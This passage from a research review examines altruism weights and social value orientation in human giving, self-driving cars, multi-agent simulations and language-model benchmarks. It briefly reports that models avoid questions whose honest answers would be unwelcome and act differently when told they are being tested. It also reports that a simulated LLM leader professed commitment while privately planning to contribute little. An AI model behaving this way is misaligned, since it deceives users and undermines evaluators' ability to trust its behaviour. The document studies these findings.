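Limited budgets probably don't explain why payments failed to rise with the number of birds. Nobody should expect a shopper to pay $8,000 for birds, but a budget only limits the most someone can pay, and most of the shoppers were probably far below that limit. Suppose someone has $200 to spare, and each dollar matters more to them as they have fewer left (their utility is the logarithm of the money remaining). If they would pay at most $25 to save 2,000 birds, a constant weight on each bird implies that they would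 pay up to $147 to save 20,000 and almost the whole $200 to save 200,000. The median shopper would have paid $25 in total in all three cases.

Warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself, more easily explains why payments stay flat. If people mostly enjoy contributing to a good cause, they have little reason to pay more when the cause is bigger, and none of the experiments with birds or sick children rules this out. Such a preference is consistent, but the explanation assumes that donors put little weight on what happens to the recipients. It also explains the water plane ratings less well, because those students were judging the benefit of a government's aid, not giving anything themselves.

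None of these defences explains why the answers change with the order of the questions. In one of Moche and colleagues' studies, Americans read that a kindergarten wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People asked only about the whole group offered $47 on average, or $2.35 per child. Others, who first said how much they would give to one child, offered $90 for the group, or $4.50 per child. The children's needs and the donors' budgets were the same in both conditions. A researcher who treated these offers as a measure of *w* would conclude that the second group of donors cared almost twice as much about each child.

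## What happens when machines are given a weight on others' outcomes?

Engineers also use altruism weights, mostly in research on self-driving cars. They usually start from an SVO angle, φ, and have the car maximise:

*U* = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

When the angle φ is 0°, only the car's own reward counts. At 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. At a negative angle, the car gains when the other loses. For angles below 90°, dividing the weighted sum of the rewards by cos(φ) gives the helping rule, with *w* = tan(φ).

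Suppose one car is on a motorway and another is on a slip road that is about to end. If the first car brakes to make a gap, it loses 2 units of reward because of the delay, and the merging car gains 6 because it doesn't have to stop.

| Angle | Value of keeping speed | Value of braking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 6 = −2 | Keep speed |
| 45° | 0 | 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 6 = 2.8 | Brake |

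The decision changes at 18.4°, where *w* is one third.

Slider scores don't convert reliably into weights, so using one in this formula can give the wrong prediction. A driver with a weight of 0.35 would brake here, but her slider score of 7.82° converts to a weight of only 0.14, so the software would predict that she keeps her speed.

Software can use the formula to predict what a human driver will do, in which case the angle is an estimate that may be wrong. It can also use the formula to decide what the car itself does, and then the designers choose the angle. A car could correctly predict that the drivers around it are selfish and still make room for them.

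### Predicting other drivers

The idea of a considerate driver is older than the use of SVO. *To Signal or Not to Signal* describes an earlier lane-change model with a "politeness" factor, which accounted for the disadvantage to other traffic. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, went further by estimating each driver's SVO angle as they drove.

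Their software first learned from recorded traffic what drivers find rewarding. It then used inverse planning, comparing the path a driver would take at each possible angle with the path the driver actually took. Since each driver's best move depends on what the others do, the software looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan.

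Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101:

| Assumption about drivers | Prediction error (first row = 1) |
|---|---|
| They treat each other as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| They respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.95 |
| They respond to each other, each with one fixed angle | 0.82 |
| They respond to each other, with angles that change during the merge | 0.75 |

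The 25% improvement over the first row comes partly from letting drivers respond to each other. Compared with the selfish version, the changing angles reduced the error by about 20%, which is still a useful gain.

The software may not have been measuring concern for others. In one merge, a driver appeared selfish, became more prosocial within a few seconds and dropped back, then appeared selfish again once the other car was in, whereas people's slider scores are fairly stable over months. The software will rate a driver as selfish if they haven't noticed the merging car, and may rate them as kind if they slow down for brake lights ahead. Its estimate can still help predict the next few seconds, but treating it as a measure of the driver's character would be risky.

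Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, possibly because they had more at stake. Suppose the software counts pushing in as a gain of 3 for the merging driver and a loss of 6 for the other. Pushing in then implies a *w* below 0.5. But if the lane is about to end and the real gain is 9, pushing in implies only that *w* is below 1.5, so even someone who values both drivers equally might do it.

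A single angle also can't describe every kind of driver. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that it doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about their own safety or anyone else's. The formula can't represent a reckless driver because the squares of its two weights, the sine and cosine of the angle, always add up to 1, so the weights can't both be small.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on when it is made. In a simulated merge, the software's estimate for a very altruistic driver (80°) was poor until the two cars were close enough to affect each other. It then improved quickly, but became less accurate again after the merge. A car that relied on an early estimate could pull out in front of someone who wasn't going to brake. Schwarting and colleagues' planner reduces this danger by treating safety limits as fixed constraints, so no angle can override them.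 They tested the planner itself only in simulation.

More recent systems still try to predict cooperation. In *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle*, Rong, Wu and colleagues (2025) include drivers' SVO in the measure they use to train a prediction model. *TGLD* (2025) describes lane-changing software that doesn't use the SVO angle and instead chooses a gap based on how cooperative nearby drivers seem. Thirty-six people tried it in a driving simulator.

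### Choosing the machine's own angle

*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) used the same formula, with angles between 0° and 90°, to make a car yield to pedestrians. Other researchers have trained machines by reinforcement learning, with others' outcomes as part of the reward.

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four self-driving cars to share a simulated motorway with simulated human drivers. Another vehicle had to merge before its lane ended or crash. The researchers designed the scenario so that no car could make enough room alone. Merges failed 74.4% of the time when only one self-driving car was altruistic, and 12.2% of the time when all four were. A lone altruist had a positive *w*, but the benefit it could provide, *B*, was usually close to zero.

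Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles and found that the best one, with the fewest crashes and failed merges, was somewhere between 0° and 90°. This angle reflects what worked in their traffic, not how much people care about each other. It also depends on the rewards they chose, because the bonus for a successful merge had about ten times as much influence on training as the other rewards. Selfish cars given the same bonus might have behaved in much the same way.

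*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) defines the angle differently. The angle sets a target ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own, and the agent loses reward as the actual ratio moves away from that target. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° earns 2 while the others average 4. If the others' average rises to 6, this agent is worse off because the split is now less equal, but an agent with the same SVO that uses the sine and cosine formula would be better off.

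McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The table shows the average total reward per group:

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
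| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The mixed population with an average of 75° did best in Cleanup, where it makes sense for some agents to clean while others pick apples. But no population had every agent at 75°, so the advantage may come from the average angle and not from the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference. In the populations of pure altruists, a few agents also got most of the rewards.

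Researchers have continued to vary this approach. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines SVO with a preference for fairness. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) uses negative angles to create hostile drivers in simulated traffic. A machine with a negative weight could be helpful here, since engineers can use such drivers to test a car safely.

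### When people know the machine will yield

A pedestrian who wants to cross must judge whether an approaching car will stop. Suppose crossing now is worth 1 to her and being hit would be worth −1,000. If human drivers stop 99.5% of the time, crossing has an expected value of about −4, so she waits. If self-driving cars stop 99.99% of the time, it has an expected value of about 0.9, so she steps out. If every pedestrian steps out, the car may hardly move on a busy street.

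*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats this as a choice between the benefits of exploiting a cautious car and the drawbacks of breaking social rules. In its virtual-reality experiment, people delivered pizza through simulated traffic, and the researchers varied whether other people or an authority might discourage them from taking advantage. Such discouragement is a possible alternative to lowering the car's angle, which would also make the car less considerate towards people who really need it to stop.

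Good predictions can create a similar problem. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, a car waiting to turn across traffic let two selfish drivers pass and then turned when an altruistic driver slowed down. This is sensible, but the considerate driver loses time. If people learn that self-driving cars wait for aggressive drivers, they have a reason to drive aggressively. Schwarting and colleagues also suggest that a car could become more competitive when it merges, as human drivers seem to. Such a car might exploit people who yield.

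*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide who goes first. In 3,456 on-screen games, one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Changing speed used up points, crossing first earned 50, and a collision left the vehicle with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers calculated both players' SVO angles throughout each game. In the best games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player going ahead and the other yielding. Both players were pushing ahead when the total was lower and holding back when it was higher.

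A machine that always yields can also cause trouble when it meets someone else who yields. A total of 90° doesn't settle who should go first, since two players at 45° also reach it. Yang and colleagues therefore gave language models two further principles: make the outcome predictable, and let whoever has the advantage go first. When identical machines played each other, those without the advantage rule consistently scored lower.

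Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained faster programs to copy one model's decisions. When a person played with a program based on all three principles, the pair scored 43% more than two people playing together. The human partners themselves also scored more with this program than with any other. The full set of principles raised the pair's total by only 12% over a version whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions first.

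Yang and colleagues calculate these angles from the players' speeds, so the angles describe movement more than motives. A pedestrian who stops to look at her phone, for example, seems altruistic. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can take turns well with people, but weaker evidence that it does so by understanding how much they care about others.

The players sat at computers, and none of the tests described here took place on a public road. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, notes that field tests are easier to run with robots that move slowly among people, but that the results may not carry over to fast traffic.

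### Whose reward, and in what units?

The formula adds one party's reward to another's, so both must be measured in the same unit. In the motorway example, the car brakes if its angle is above 18.4°. If an engineer measured the merging car's reward in units half as large, its gain would be 12 instead of 6, and the car would brake at any angle above 9.5°. The change of unit would make the car more generous at the same angle, although nobody had decided that it should be.

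Cars move faster than pedestrians, so Yang and colleagues doubled the pedestrian's speed in the calculation to make the two more comparable. That is reasonable for speed, but it doesn't help compare a driver's one-minute delay with a pedestrian's broken leg. Putting both outcomes on a single scale requires an exchange rate between them, and the choice of rate may matter more than the angle.

Engineers also have to decide who counts as the "other". Suppose five cars behind the first car would each lose 1 unit if it braked. If the first car is set to 45° and considers only the merging car, braking is worth 0.71 × (−2 + 6), or 2.8. If it counts everyone, the value is 0.71 × (−2 + 6 − 5), or −0.7, and it should keep its speed. Toghi and colleagues considered the similar objection that their altruistic cars slowed other traffic to let one vehicle in. In their simulation, both human-driven and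 self-driving vehicles still travelled farther on average than when the self-driving cars were selfish.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) deals with the problem by having each car account for the extra delay it causes to all traffic, not just to one neighbour. But the car still can't control how other drivers respond. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves that adding altruistic cars can reduce the total cost to society, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on the road network. For example, if altruistic cars take a slower road to relieve a busy one, selfish drivers may fill the space they leave.

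*SocialDriveGen* argues that a car's concern for other drivers can realistically extend only to things it can infer, such as their safety and comfort, because their goals are usually hidden. The car may detect that a driver wants to change lanes, but not that she is taking someone to hospital.

### Language models with an assigned orientation

Researchers can also give a language model an SVO by describing one in its instructions. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models behave more like people in the *Centipede Game*. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop the game and keep 75% of a growing pot. A final pass after six turns leaves both players with nothing in one version and with equal shares in the other.

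A large enough positive weight *w* on the other player's outcome makes it worthwhile to pass even if the other player will stop next. On the third turn, a player can take 90 and leave 30, or pass and expect to get 40 while the other gets 120. Passing is better if 40 + 120*w* is more than 90 + 30*w*, so *w* must be above 0.56. On the first turn it only has to be above 0.2, and on the fifth it must be above 0.69. Someone with a fixed weight of 0.6 should therefore pass on the first and third turns but stop on the fifth.

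Saponara and colleagues gave eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba the slider choices of real people, using 56 different sets of answers. They then combined the models' decisions in proportion to how common each set was, and compared the results with those of 164 people who had played one version and 162 who had played the other. The table shows the average gap between the models' and people's chances of stopping on each turn:

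| Version | No assigned SVO | Assigned SVO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at the end | 32 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| Equal shares at the end | 46 percentage points | 28 percentage points |

Assigning an SVO reduced the average model's error by 25% in the first version and 36% in the second. Models with more prosocial profiles also passed more often, as more prosocial people do. But the remaining errors were large. A player who tossed a coin on every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did in the version that could end with nothing, and better than three of them did in the other version.

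In the equal-shares version, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely, but it usually failed a test on the rules. A model can therefore resemble people on average without following the game as they do. Saponara and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so newer models that use it may behave differently. When the models had no assigned SVO, their slider scores changed with the wording and the order of the options.

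An SVO can also have unexpected effects on a group. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had a language model play all five members of a settlement on Mars. The players could work to maintain the settlement or to earn points for themselves, and everyone lost if the settlement collapsed. The player with an SVO of −15° spent about 3 units of time per round on maintenance and finished with 10 points, while the player at 60° spent about 7 units and finished with 4 points.

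In games with a leader, the settlement was *less* likely to survive if the leader had a high SVO. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders persuaded others to do more maintenance, while altruistic leaders were already doing nearly as much as they could. In one game, a selfish leader told the group that the settlement's health came first but privately planned to contribute very little.

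People probably would not behave this way. When Slumbers and colleagues gave the model descriptions of four cultural outlooks, its total spending on maintenance ranged from 13 to 34 units, whereas people with those outlooks had shown no significant difference in spending. The model seems to have exaggerated the effect of the outlooks, and may have done the same with SVO.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found the opposite effect of a leader's SVO. Their simulated groups harvested a shared resource that grew back if they left enough of it. Leaders proposed a policy for the whole group, and in some groups the other agents elected a leader in every cycle. These are the results for groups of eight played by GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful:

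| Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Always competitive | 1.1 | 101 |
| Always individualistic | 3.2 | 165 |
| Always prosocial | 5.8 | 221 |
| Always altruistic | 5.2 | 182 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes. In this table, however, elected leaders did worse than a permanent prosocial leader, so the main benefit of elections may be avoiding a permanent bad leader.

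The difference between the two simulations probably has a lot to do with how much harm a selfish leader could do. In the Mars simulation, others could make up for a leader who did little maintenance. In Faulkner and colleagues' groups, permanent competitive leaders took an average of 35 units per cycle, when a sustainable share was about 6, and the resource usually ran out almost immediately. Permanent altruistic leaders took only 3, and their groups harvested less in total than those with prosocial leaders, perhaps because they left too much unharvested.

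## Can human helping serve as a benchmark for artificial helpers?

"This agent helps as people do" could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the agent helps equally often. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study of everyday scenes said they would help in 72% of cases. Two very different agents could match that figure, as these invented numbers show:

| Kind of scene | People | Agent A | Agent B |
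|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit, low cost | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| High benefit, high cost | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Low benefit, low cost | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Low benefit, high cost | 46% | 44% | 72% |
| Average | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Agent A helps in the same situations as people do. Agent B ignores the situation, so it is as likely to take on a burdensome job that does little good as to hand someone a can from the top shelf.

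Even an agent that matches people scene by scene may have a different altruism weight, *w*. Suppose the cost in every scene of a test is 30% of the benefit. A helper with *w* = 0.4 and β = 1 helps as often as one with *w* = 0.35 and β = 2. If the benefit is 10 and the cost is 3, both help 73% of the time. If the cost rises to 5, the first helps 27% of the time and the second 5%. To compare weights, researchers need scenes in which cost and benefit vary independently.

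Agents with the same weights could also reach their choices by different processes. One might estimate what the shopper gains from the can, while another reproduces what people usually do in stories about supermarkets. Researchers could tell them apart by adding to the story that the shopper is jumping for exercise and doesn't want the can. Fornari and colleagues did something similar with people, removing the money or the shocks to see whether choices changed.

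*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that any such match depends partly on a *linking hypothesis*, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human behaviour. When half of people help in some scene, it would be right for a model to help on half of its attempts if each person were undecided. But the same 50% could come from some people who always help and others who never do.

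### Tests of altruism

Many tests of language models have no human comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested 24 models in three ways. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. They chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. They also rated their own altruism on a 15-item questionnaire.

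All 24 models tended to associate the positive words with concern for others. On average, they chose the generous option 65.6% of the time, with individual models ranging from 48% to 85%. Their self-ratings averaged 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5%. Andric calls the 12-point difference between the self-ratings and the choices a "virtue signaling gap". Neither the word sorting nor the self-ratings reliably predicted a model's choices, although with only 24 models the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

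The gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 5.65 doesn't imply any particular share of generous choices, and that share depends on the situations. In one situation, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and waiting may be good advice. The share also depends on the answer format. In a pilot that offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time. Andric recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour, which would be a fairer comparison if the predictions covered the same choices.

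In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured which beneficiaries the language model Qwen3-32B preferred to help. They offered it pairs of tasks, and it had to complete the one it chose. A task could benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The researchers also tested copies they had trained on invented documents, including "antisocial" copies whose documents described AI users as mostly exploiting other people.

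They fitted a utility to each beneficiary. Softmax converts the differences between these utilities into the chance that a model picks the user's task when the tasks are otherwise equal:

| Alternative to helping the user | Original model | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a third party | 83% | 54% |
| Benefiting itself | 94% | 71% |
| Benefiting nobody | 95% | 80% |

The training clearly weakened the preference for helping users. These numbers show whom the model favours, but they aren't altruism weights. Helping the user took no more work than the alternative, so the numbers don't measure what the model would give up to help. Kumar and colleagues also didn't offer the same choices to people.

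*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents could give up some of their own satisfaction to benefit others. It placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Satisfaction peaks when a neighbourhood is half full, and falls more slowly as it fills further than as it empties. An agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 30 to one of 20 lowers its own satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.84, but raises the combined satisfaction of the other agents by 1.38.

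Li and colleagues counted a move as altruistic if it raised the group's total satisfaction without raising the mover's own. This was true of 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves and none of o3-mini's. More than half of o3-mini's moves lowered the total without making the mover worse off. Some models made more altruistic moves when agents could post appeals on a message board. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 0% to 23%.

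The helping rule makes the altruistic moves look less impressive. In the example, moving is worthwhile for anyone with a *w* above 0.06 / 1.38, or about 0.04, so even people who value a stranger at one ninth of themselves should move. The instructions also told agents to consider both the group's satisfaction and their own, so their concern wasn't entirely spontaneous. Gemini's percentages are exactly what 7 altruistic moves out of 13 would produce, so they may come from very few decisions. Li and colleagues suggest that the more self-interested models are better stand-ins for people, but leave the comparison with people to future work.

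Overall rates of giving can also depend heavily on which situations a test includes. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), agents based on the main model gave to a partner by default. They stopped giving completely after a single report that this partner had kept an earlier donation, while the same report about someone else had no detectable effect. If 28% of partners had such a report against them, these agents would match the human figure of 72% by accident.

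A more informative design varies the situation for both models and people. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares language models with human proposers as the amount of money changes. This can show whether the two respond similarly to higher stakes, even if one is always more generous.

### Reading emotions and helping at home

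Tests of emotion inference have much better human data. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, made 1,280 questions from 20 background stories. In one story, Amy has applied to two colleges. The reader learns which one she wanted, whether she thought she could influence the decision and which one accepted her, then judges how she feels. In other questions, the reader works backwards, for example from her feelings to what happened. The study had 567 participants, and about 20 answered each question.

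When judging emotions in stories like Amy's, participants agreed with the majority of the others 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority 62% of the time. In another set of stories, Claude agreed with the majority more often than participants did about what happened (89% against 76%), but less often about whether the person felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking models to reason step by step raised agreement by about 7 percentage points overall.

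A model can match the majority answer more often than the average participant does without being more humanlike. If 64% of people think Amy is disappointed and 36% think she is frustrated, a model that always answers "disappointed" scores 100%, but its answers show none of the disagreement among people. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also compared how widely each model's answers and people's answers were spread. The models did better than random guessing, though less consistently when judging what someone had wanted or expected.

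The human answers were essential for scoring. In one set of stories, participants agreed with one another about emotions 69% of the time, but with the answers predicted by psychological theory only 41% of the time. A benchmark based on the theory alone would have marked many ordinary human answers as wrong.

Household benchmarks test whether an agent can act usefully on what it infers. In *Watch-And-Help*, which Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced in 2020, an artificial helper watches a simulated person called Alice do a household task once and infers her goal. It then tries to help her reach the same goal faster in a different home. Puig and colleagues also tested helpers with real people, who rated them.

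This covers goal inference and planning, which many questionnaires leave out. But the helper's job is always to help, so its success is little evidence of how much it would sacrifice to help. Speed can also be the wrong measure of benefit, since a helper that ties a child's shoes every morning would score better than one that lets her practise.

### Does giving by language models look human?

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 language models for biases in giving across 51,955 trials. Many of the experiments adapted those of Small and colleagues and of Kogut and Ritov. The models decided how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. On average they gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to victims described by statistics, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

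Raiyan concludes that models have inherited a human bias and often exaggerate it, comparing them with an older human estimate of 0.10. Given how weak the effect now looks in people, a model with *no* identifiable victim effect would probably be a closer match. Models also differed widely around their average of 0.22. The effect was 1.56 for Kimi K2.5 and −0.85 for GPT-5.2, which gave more to the statistical victims.

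People who were taught about the effect cut their gifts to identified victims. Models taught about it gave those victims the same amount but gave less to statistical victims, so the gap widened from $0.36 to $0.54. Raiyan describes this as a close replication because total giving fell in both cases, but the pattern across victims is nearly the opposite.

The models' responses to the number of victims look more human. They gave $3.29 for one victim and $2.38 for three million. With full descriptions, they gave $3.60 for a single victim and $3.59 for a group of eight, much like the people in the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment.

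These figures depend partly on how the models are prompted. Asking the models to think step by step increased the identifiable victim effect from 0.15 to 0.41, while asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated it. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) found that wording also mattered when models divided aid between people. The median model gave $165 more to people whose need had structural causes than to people who had caused their own need. Adding a phrase about who was "most deserving of support" increased the gap to $381. The ranking of models was more stable, so comparisons between models may be safer than claims about how any one model gives.

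### Four objections to these tests

*The models may have read the experiments.* Raiyan's prompts include Rokia, the girl from the original appeals, and models correctly described the identifiable victim effect about 94% of the time when asked. They could therefore be recognising the experiment and repeating its published result. However, several models showed the reverse effect, and their response to teaching also differed from the published one, so memory can't explain all of their behaviour. Researchers can also test models on new items, as Gandhi and colleagues did by generating stories from a template.

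One objection is that a model gives up nothing when it donates imaginary money. Most of the people in the comparison studies also gave up nothing, so the comparison is at least consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides a better reply, because it made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models preferred shorter tasks more strongly when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. In the helping rule, a cost is anything that makes an option less attractive, so tedious work could serve as *C* whether or not the model feels anything.

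Combining this with Kumar and colleagues' beneficiaries would properly test *w*. Suppose a model will sort up to 50 lists for some benefit to itself, but only 40 for the same benefit to a user. If each list is equally tedious, its weight on the user is 40 / 50, or 0.8. Without such a trade-off, differences between beneficiaries can be misleading. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), five of nine models changed how they gambled with tokens depending on whom they were playing for, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. That caution may be considerate, but it doesn't show generosity, because a model can be careful with someone else's tokens without giving up any of its own.

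*Most of the evidence comes from Western or English-speaking settings.* Andric acknowledges this limitation for the 17 situations, Raiyan used only English prompts, and Gandhi and colleagues' participants were native English speakers. A benchmark can still be useful if researchers state which population it represents, and they can add other populations. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a study of how people allocate humanitarian aid, with 27 dilemmas in six languages, including Arabic and Russian. But translation alone won't produce a representative sample, especially when a session takes about forty minutes. The researchers have validated their model of these judgments only on simulated participants.

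A model's behavior may differ from what it says. Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. Their estimate implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A questionnaire about honesty or kindness could easily miss this avoidance.

The remedy is to observe what models do, but then the human data must also come from actions. The 72% in Wu and colleagues' study reflects what people said they would do, so an agent that actually helped in 72% of scenes might be much more helpful than people are.

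Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' willingness to start a war changed when they were told, in one added sentence, that they were being tested for alignment with human values. People also behave differently when someone is watching, so this doesn't rule out a comparison, but researchers should place some of the choices inside ordinary work without announcing a test.

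### Asking the people who were helped

A sound benchmark would give people and agents the same new situations, with real consequences, and independently vary the benefit to the recipient, what the helper gives up, and the relationship between them. It would word each situation in several ways and report results for each situation separately. It would also measure how closely people's choices agree with one another. If the average choices of two random halves of the human sample correlate at 0.90 across situations, an agent that correlates with people at 0.88 is already close to the limit.

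Even a perfect match with human helpers wouldn't show that an artificial helper's help was good. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues in which third-party evaluators judged AI to be more compassionate than expert humans. But third-party evaluators don't experience the results of the help. A grieving man, for example, knows better than they do whether a surprise party helped him.

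Researchers should therefore collect ratings from everyone who asked for help, including the people the agent turned away. Suppose 100 people ask an agent for help. It helps 60, who rate it 9 out of 10, and turns away 40, who rate it 2. A human who gets the same number of requests helps 90 people, who give a rating of 8, and turns away 10, who give a rating of 2. The agent has the higher average among people who got help, but the human has the higher average among everyone who asked, 7.4 to 6.2.

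Recipients' ratings can also reward flattery. Someone who asks whether their business plan will work may prefer false encouragement, and the models in Wang and colleagues' study tended to avoid such questions. A second rating months later would help, especially alongside a record of what happened to the business. For a child learning to tie her shoes, the equivalent is checking whether she can tie them without the helper there.

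## Should artificial helpers aim to care as people do?

Suppose an AI assistant has ten hours of computing time to use overnight. Its user, Elena, wants it to plan her holiday. It could also work for a charity with a long queue of strangers who need help appealing against eviction. An hour spent on one stranger's appeal is worth 10 to that stranger. The first hour on the holiday is worth 8 to Elena, the second 4 and the *n*th 8/*n*, because each extra hour improves the plan less.

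If each hour goes wherever the weighted benefit is largest, the weights decide how the assistant spends the night:

| Rule | Hours for Elena | Hours for strangers | Total benefit, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Elena counts twice as much as a stranger | 1 | 9 | 98 |
| Everyone counts equally, but with numbing | 4 | 6 | 77 |
| Human weights for a close friend and a stranger | 6 | 4 | 60 |
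| Only Elena counts | 10 | 0 | 23 |

The human weights are 0.86 for the closest person, from Qi's participants, and one ninth for a stranger, from Stanley and colleagues' participants. A sixth hour for Elena is then worth 0.86 × 8/6, or 1.15, and an hour for a stranger is worth 10/9, or 1.11, so the sixth hour still goes to Elena. In the row with numbing, the value of helping strangers grows only with the square root of their number.

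An assistant that copied these human weights would spend most of the night on a holiday plan while people lost their homes. There are serious arguments for building an assistant like this, even though that result sounds bad.

### Reasons to copy people

People have a lifetime of practice at predicting how other people will care. They can estimate how much someone values them after seeing that person make a couple of choices. They may also find an assistant easier to rely on if its priorities resemble a friend's.

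They may also want to matter to whoever looks after them. Research that Myers and Everett review found that people think less of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative, even when helping the stranger clearly does more good. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, applies this idea to machines, with the hypothesis that users won't find a relationship significant if the system treats everyone identically. In the proposed design, every user gets a guaranteed minimum of service. The system then shares out what is left, such as opportunities to contact users unprompted, in proportion to:

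trust × (1 − e^(−*d*/12))

Here *d* is the number of conversational turns a user has taken, and trust is a stored number between 0 and 1. A user with 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.77, while a newcomer with 4 turns and a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.03. Cochinescu tested the system on constructed relationships, not on people, so it is unknown whether anyone would feel valued by it. The formula also has no term for need. Trust rises faster when users write longer messages, so a talkative user with a trivial request would get more of the surplus than a newcomer in a crisis.

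Partiality might also be right, regardless of what people expect. Gopnik and colleagues point out that caregiving puts particular people first, which conflicts with both moral impartiality and the aim of doing the greatest good for the greatest number. They cite Carol Gilligan, whose work helped found *care ethics*, an approach that starts from responsibilities within relationships. *Eigenism* (2026) similarly argues that our concern for others should match how connected we are to them. On this view, a parent who saves their own child from a fire instead of two strangers is recognising a real connection and isn't biased.

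These arguments support giving Elena some priority, but they don't support any particular number. The assistant also isn't her parent, and if its only connection with her is a week of conversations about flights, a principle that ties concern to connectedness gives her only a small advantage over the people in the queue.

A more practical argument is that human care is the only kind anyone has seen work, so a designer who built an entirely different kind would have no example to check it against. Language models also learn from human writing, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the AI company Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude, expects the model to reason with human concepts by default. However, these are mainly reasons to keep the general pattern of human care, such as noticing need and respecting people's wishes, so designers need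 not copy the weight of one ninth.

### Human limits and human differences

The fact that people give strangers a low weight doesn't show that they should. Lugrin and colleagues found that people approve of much more generosity than they practise, so there isn't even a single human standard to copy. A machine trained on people's judgments would behave quite differently from one trained on their conduct.

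Human helping also reflects some limits that machines don't share. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, note that AI systems can help many people at once without tiring or burning out from sharing their distress. An assistant that copied people's reluctance to exert themselves for strangers might refuse to help with the longest eviction forms, even though the work wouldn't tire it.

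Numbing is even worse to copy. In the table, it moves four hours to Elena, even though everyone starts with equal weight and she needs the help less.

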